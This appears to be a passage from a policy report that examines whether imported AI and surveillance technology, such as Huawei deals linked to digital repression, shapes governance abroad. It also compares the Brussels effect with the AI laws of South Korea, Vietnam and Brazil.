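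Beraja and colleagues themselves suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards tighter political control. Purchases of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, which fits that explanation.

They also found that only one of the 21 heaviest buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23 countries. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heaviest buyers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

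### Huawei equipment and digital repression

Carter and Carter studied a wider range of technology. Their data cover 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth about $1.6 billion and mostly in telecommunications. To measure repression, they used experts' scores for how much each government filtered the internet, shut it down, monitored social media and arrested people for what they posted.

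They used countries that had no Huawei deal to estimate how customers' scores would have changed without one. Their method, called *generalised synthetic control*, finds common trends in the scores of countries without a deal. It then measures how closely each Huawei customer followed those trends for at least five years before its deal, and projects the customer's score forward. If a country's filtering score rose by 0.6 after the deal but was projected to rise by 0.2, the method would attribute the remaining 0.4 to the deal.

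The table gives the average effects for deals worth at least $1 million.

| Type of repression | Change in autocracies | Change in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Social media monitoring | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Arrests for online content | +0.21 | −0.18 |

All four estimates for autocracies are statistically significant, but none for democracies are. On the filtering scale, the average autocracy scores 2.22 points above the average democracy, so an increase of 0.40 is about 18% of the difference. The effects took a year or two to appear and lasted at least ten years after the deal. The result for monitoring in democracies is uncertain because the estimate, though half as large as in autocracies, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

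Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to buy from Huawei, after controlling for population, income and Chinese aid. This differs from the pattern for facial recognition, probably because almost every government wants a telephone network. The finding also makes it less likely that Huawei's customers were just the governments most inclined to repression. Neither other kinds of Chinese aid nor the general growth of internet access had the same effect as buying from Huawei.

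A ruler who decides to crush an opposition movement may order new equipment and tighten censorship in the same year. This alternative explanation is hard to exclude because the comparison countries made no such decision, and Carter and Carter's adjustments for protests, coups and elections would capture it only partly.

### Which came first in particular countries

Uganda passed important parts of its law on surveillance and online speech before it received Huawei's cameras. Huawei then made it easier for the government to do what it had already decided to allow. The government gave itself the power to monitor private communications in 2010 and wide powers over online speech in 2011. It received Huawei's Safe City equipment for Kampala in 2015, and by 2018 the police were tracking Bobi Wine with Huawei's help. Another law on online speech followed in 2022.

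Venezuela is a better example of a government learning from an exporter. Officials there worked with ZTE on an identity card that records people's voting, party membership and use of social media. An adviser who later objected to the project said, "What we saw in China changed everything." But the adviser also said the officials had been looking for a way to control citizens, so they seem to have learned mainly how to do it from China.

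Costa Rica was Huawei's fourth-largest customer in these data, and its institutions resisted surveillance. In 2020 prosecutors raided the president's offices over a unit that had collected confidential personal data, and the president soon closed the unit. Carter and Carter found that in democracies, independent media, working courts and active civil society groups appeared to protect people from digital repression. Zambia's elected government, by contrast, used Huawei's help to track and arrest journalists.

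Other writers warn against overstating the influence of Chinese technology. ICTworks points out that the causal evidence is often weak and that Chinese systems can be "chaotic" in practice. War on the Rocks notes that suppliers in democracies also sell powerful tools to repressive governments.

These studies support a limited version of the claim that governance follows technology. Imported equipment can help a government repress people more effectively, but whether it does depends largely on the government's existing aims and on the country's courts and media. The evidence is also an imperfect guide to language models, because the data end before ChatGPT appeared and because a chatbot that answers passport questions gives a ministry much less power over citizens than facial recognition gives a police force.

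### How EU rules spread without European models

The European Union has influenced AI law abroad without leading the export of models. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence the *Brussels effect*. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises her explanation that companies often follow European rules even where those rules have no legal force, because they need access to the European market.

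A company is more likely to apply an EU rule worldwide when treating Europe separately is expensive. Suppose the EU requires detailed risk documents, and supplying them to the rest of the world would cost a developer an extra $5 million a year. The developer will supply them only if keeping two sets of documents costs more than that, which is unlikely. If the EU instead required a change to the model itself, a separate European version might cost $50 million to train and maintain, which would give the developer a strong reason to release the European version everywhere.

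Experts disagree about which case is closer to the truth. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports arguments on both sides. One is that most AI rules affect only paperwork, so companies can comply in Europe and do less elsewhere. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself. Companies that sign the code would therefore probably use those measures worldwide, but signing is voluntary.

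The EU's privacy law has had a clearer effect on AI companies than its AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the privacy law's terms in their privacy policies, while only the French company Mistral explicitly referred to the AI Act. But this was an early test. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026.

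Technical standards have not settled the matter either. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or follow guidance from the American agency NIST. But *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that neither proves compliance with the EU's Act. Only standards adopted under the Act can create a legal presumption of compliance, and the EU had no such standard yet for general-purpose models when Schwab and colleagues finished their survey in July 2026.

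### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

Governments can also copy EU rules into their own law. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of general-purpose AI to the EU's 2024 AI Act rather than to either of the countries that make the leading models. Besides the EU, they survey 19 jurisdictions that have to govern powerful models built elsewhere. Of these, only South Korea had a binding, economy-wide requirement for model providers to assess serious risks.

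South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Asia's AI laws are finally here and they couldn't be more different*. Of the laws surveyed, only the Korean and EU laws can cover a model because of its measured capability or because an authority has designated it. Korea's July 2026 amendments included a provision for public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases. Companies have complained about the criteria for "high-impact" AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

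The Korean government has preferred guidance to punishment in the first year of its AI Basic Act. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud division praised this approach as an example for other countries. A foreign supplier may find it easier to influence how strictly officials apply a law than to block it, although Amazon's praise does not show that it influenced Korea's approach.

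Vietnam passed its AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law Foundation and Outlook* (2026). IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026) reports that the law draws on the EU's AI Act in particular, and that a Vietnamese official said it ensures more safety than South Korea's law and promotes development as Japan does.

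Vietnam had commercial reasons to follow Europe. MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that a formal law helps the country remain a credible trading partner under its free trade agreement with the EU. But Vietnam adopted the EU's risk categories and not its institutions. Providers classify their own systems and notify a ministry, and the prime minister decides which systems count as high-risk. The law also places broad bans on forged material that threatens national security or public order.

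Those bans, and the duty to notify a ministry before launching riskier systems, may look more Chinese than European. Vietnamese officials might have reasons not to mention borrowing from China. But Vietnam has its own history of punishing dissent, so its rules on political content need not have come with Chinese software. In December 2025, Vietnam sentenced a Berlin-based journalist in his absence to 17 years in prison, partly over deepfakes of its leaders.

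Vietnam based its new law partly on Europe's, even though American technology was already important in the country. A local company used Nvidia's technology to supply medical AI to doctors, and firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm had invested there. A trade group for companies including Amazon, Google and Meta warned that rushed implementation of the law could keep companies out of the market. Another, which represents OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that it had too little time to comment. If rules followed products, American suppliers should have been comfortable with the law. The trade groups may still win changes to the detailed rules.

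Brazil's main AI bill would place mandatory duties on model providers, as the EU and Korea do, but it is not yet law. The Senate has approved it, and the lower house was still considering it on 1 October 2026, together with 37 related proposals (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Congress had put off the vote until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

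Brazil has narrower rules in force, and they came from its own institutions. One governs how courts use AI, and another, from the electoral court, covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in many places. About four in five of the public bodies in their survey had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and duties usually fell on organisations that those bodies already regulated. A country's existing regulators may therefore shape its AI rules more than where its models come from.

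These three countries show that a government can use American or Chinese technology and still model its laws on those of a third party, but they cannot prove that suppliers have no influence.

### China's proposals and America's terms

China has promoted its approach mainly through diplomacy. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan to help developing countries build AI skills and in 2025 by a Global AI Governance Action Plan. At a United Nations meeting in May 2026, a Chinese vice minister promoted China's role in international AI rules. GPPi also mentions the launch of a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization.

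These proposals and forums do not by themselves change another country's law. China's domestic rules are much more specific about training data, permitted content and registration. A developing country could welcome China's offer of training at the United Nations without adopting China's rules on what chatbots may say about protests.

Wong and Fedasiuk fear that the spread of cheap Chinese models will entrench Chinese standards. They also expect rules to affect sales, because countries with rules like China's would be easier for Chinese companies to sell in and more expensive for American ones. But they acknowledge that China's diplomacy may have been "more performative than substantive". There is no clear example yet of a country copying China's content rules because it had adopted Chinese models.

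Rhodium Group describes a slower strategy, in which China proves a technology at home and then uses that success to shape global standards in favour of its companies. Rhodium's main examples are wireless networks and connected industry. Shaping standards in those fields could make Chinese equipment easier to sell without spreading any Chinese rules on political speech.

The United States' export programme excludes Chinese models and normally requires companies to show that at least 51% of the value of their hardware is American. These terms restrict what a buyer can get in a subsidised package, but the buyer doesn't have to change its laws and can still run a Chinese model separately. American export controls go further. They can limit who may use the equipment, and a buyer may have to adopt American security practices to get it.

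It is also unclear which American AI law another country would copy, since most new American rules have come from states such as California. The head of the American delegation at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. An importing country that followed the federal government's example would mostly leave AI companies alone. South Korea and Vietnam have not done so, although American diplomats could still persuade them to apply their AI laws lightly.

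### How hard each kind of influence is to undo

Changing a model does not automatically change the rules or habits that came with it. Some take much more work to undo than others.

| Mechanism | What could remain after the model has gone | How a country could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Secrecy or exclusivity | Renegotiate, or wait for the terms to expire |
| Loan conditions | Promises to the lender | Repay or refinance the loan |
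| Technical standards | Tests and software built around them | Accept a second standard during a changeover |
| Training | Officials' habits and contacts | Retrain or replace staff |
| Legal advice | A law and the agency that applies it | Pass a new law, or change the detailed rules |
| Local firms that benefit | Lobbying for the old rules | Compensate the firms or overrule them |

Contracts and loans are probably the easiest to escape, because most have an end date. A standard can last longer if auditors and suppliers rely on it in their work, but a government can accept two standards at once, just as some televisions could handle both PAL and SECAM broadcasts.

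Training is harder to reverse because no single decision cancels it. A police officer who learned to intercept messages in 2018 still knows how after the engineers have left. Carter and Carter's finding that repression remained higher ten years after a Huawei deal fits this, but the study did not follow countries that removed the equipment, so it cannot separate the effect of learned habits from that of equipment that still works.

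Local firms may be the most persistent influence, since they can keep defending a rule for as long as it earns them money. But the firms that gain most from a rule may be exporters in the country that imported the AI, as in the Guatemalan example. Their lobbying would then preserve the rules of their country's largest export market, which may not be the country that supplied the AI.

Vietnam's government could tighten or relax much of the country's AI law without a vote in the National Assembly. Of the law's 35 provisions, 17 leave details to the government, and the prime minister is due to update the list of high-risk systems every year. This makes foreign influence easier for the government to reverse, but gives citizens less protection against sudden changes.

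A copied law also doesn't change when the original does. In July 2026, seven months after Vietnam passed its law, the EU amended its AI Act to simplify how it works in practice (regulation cited in *MARLA*, 2026). Vietnam will keep the European ideas it borrowed in 2025 until its own officials or legislators change them. A company that rents a closed model, by contrast, has to accept the supplier's new rules.
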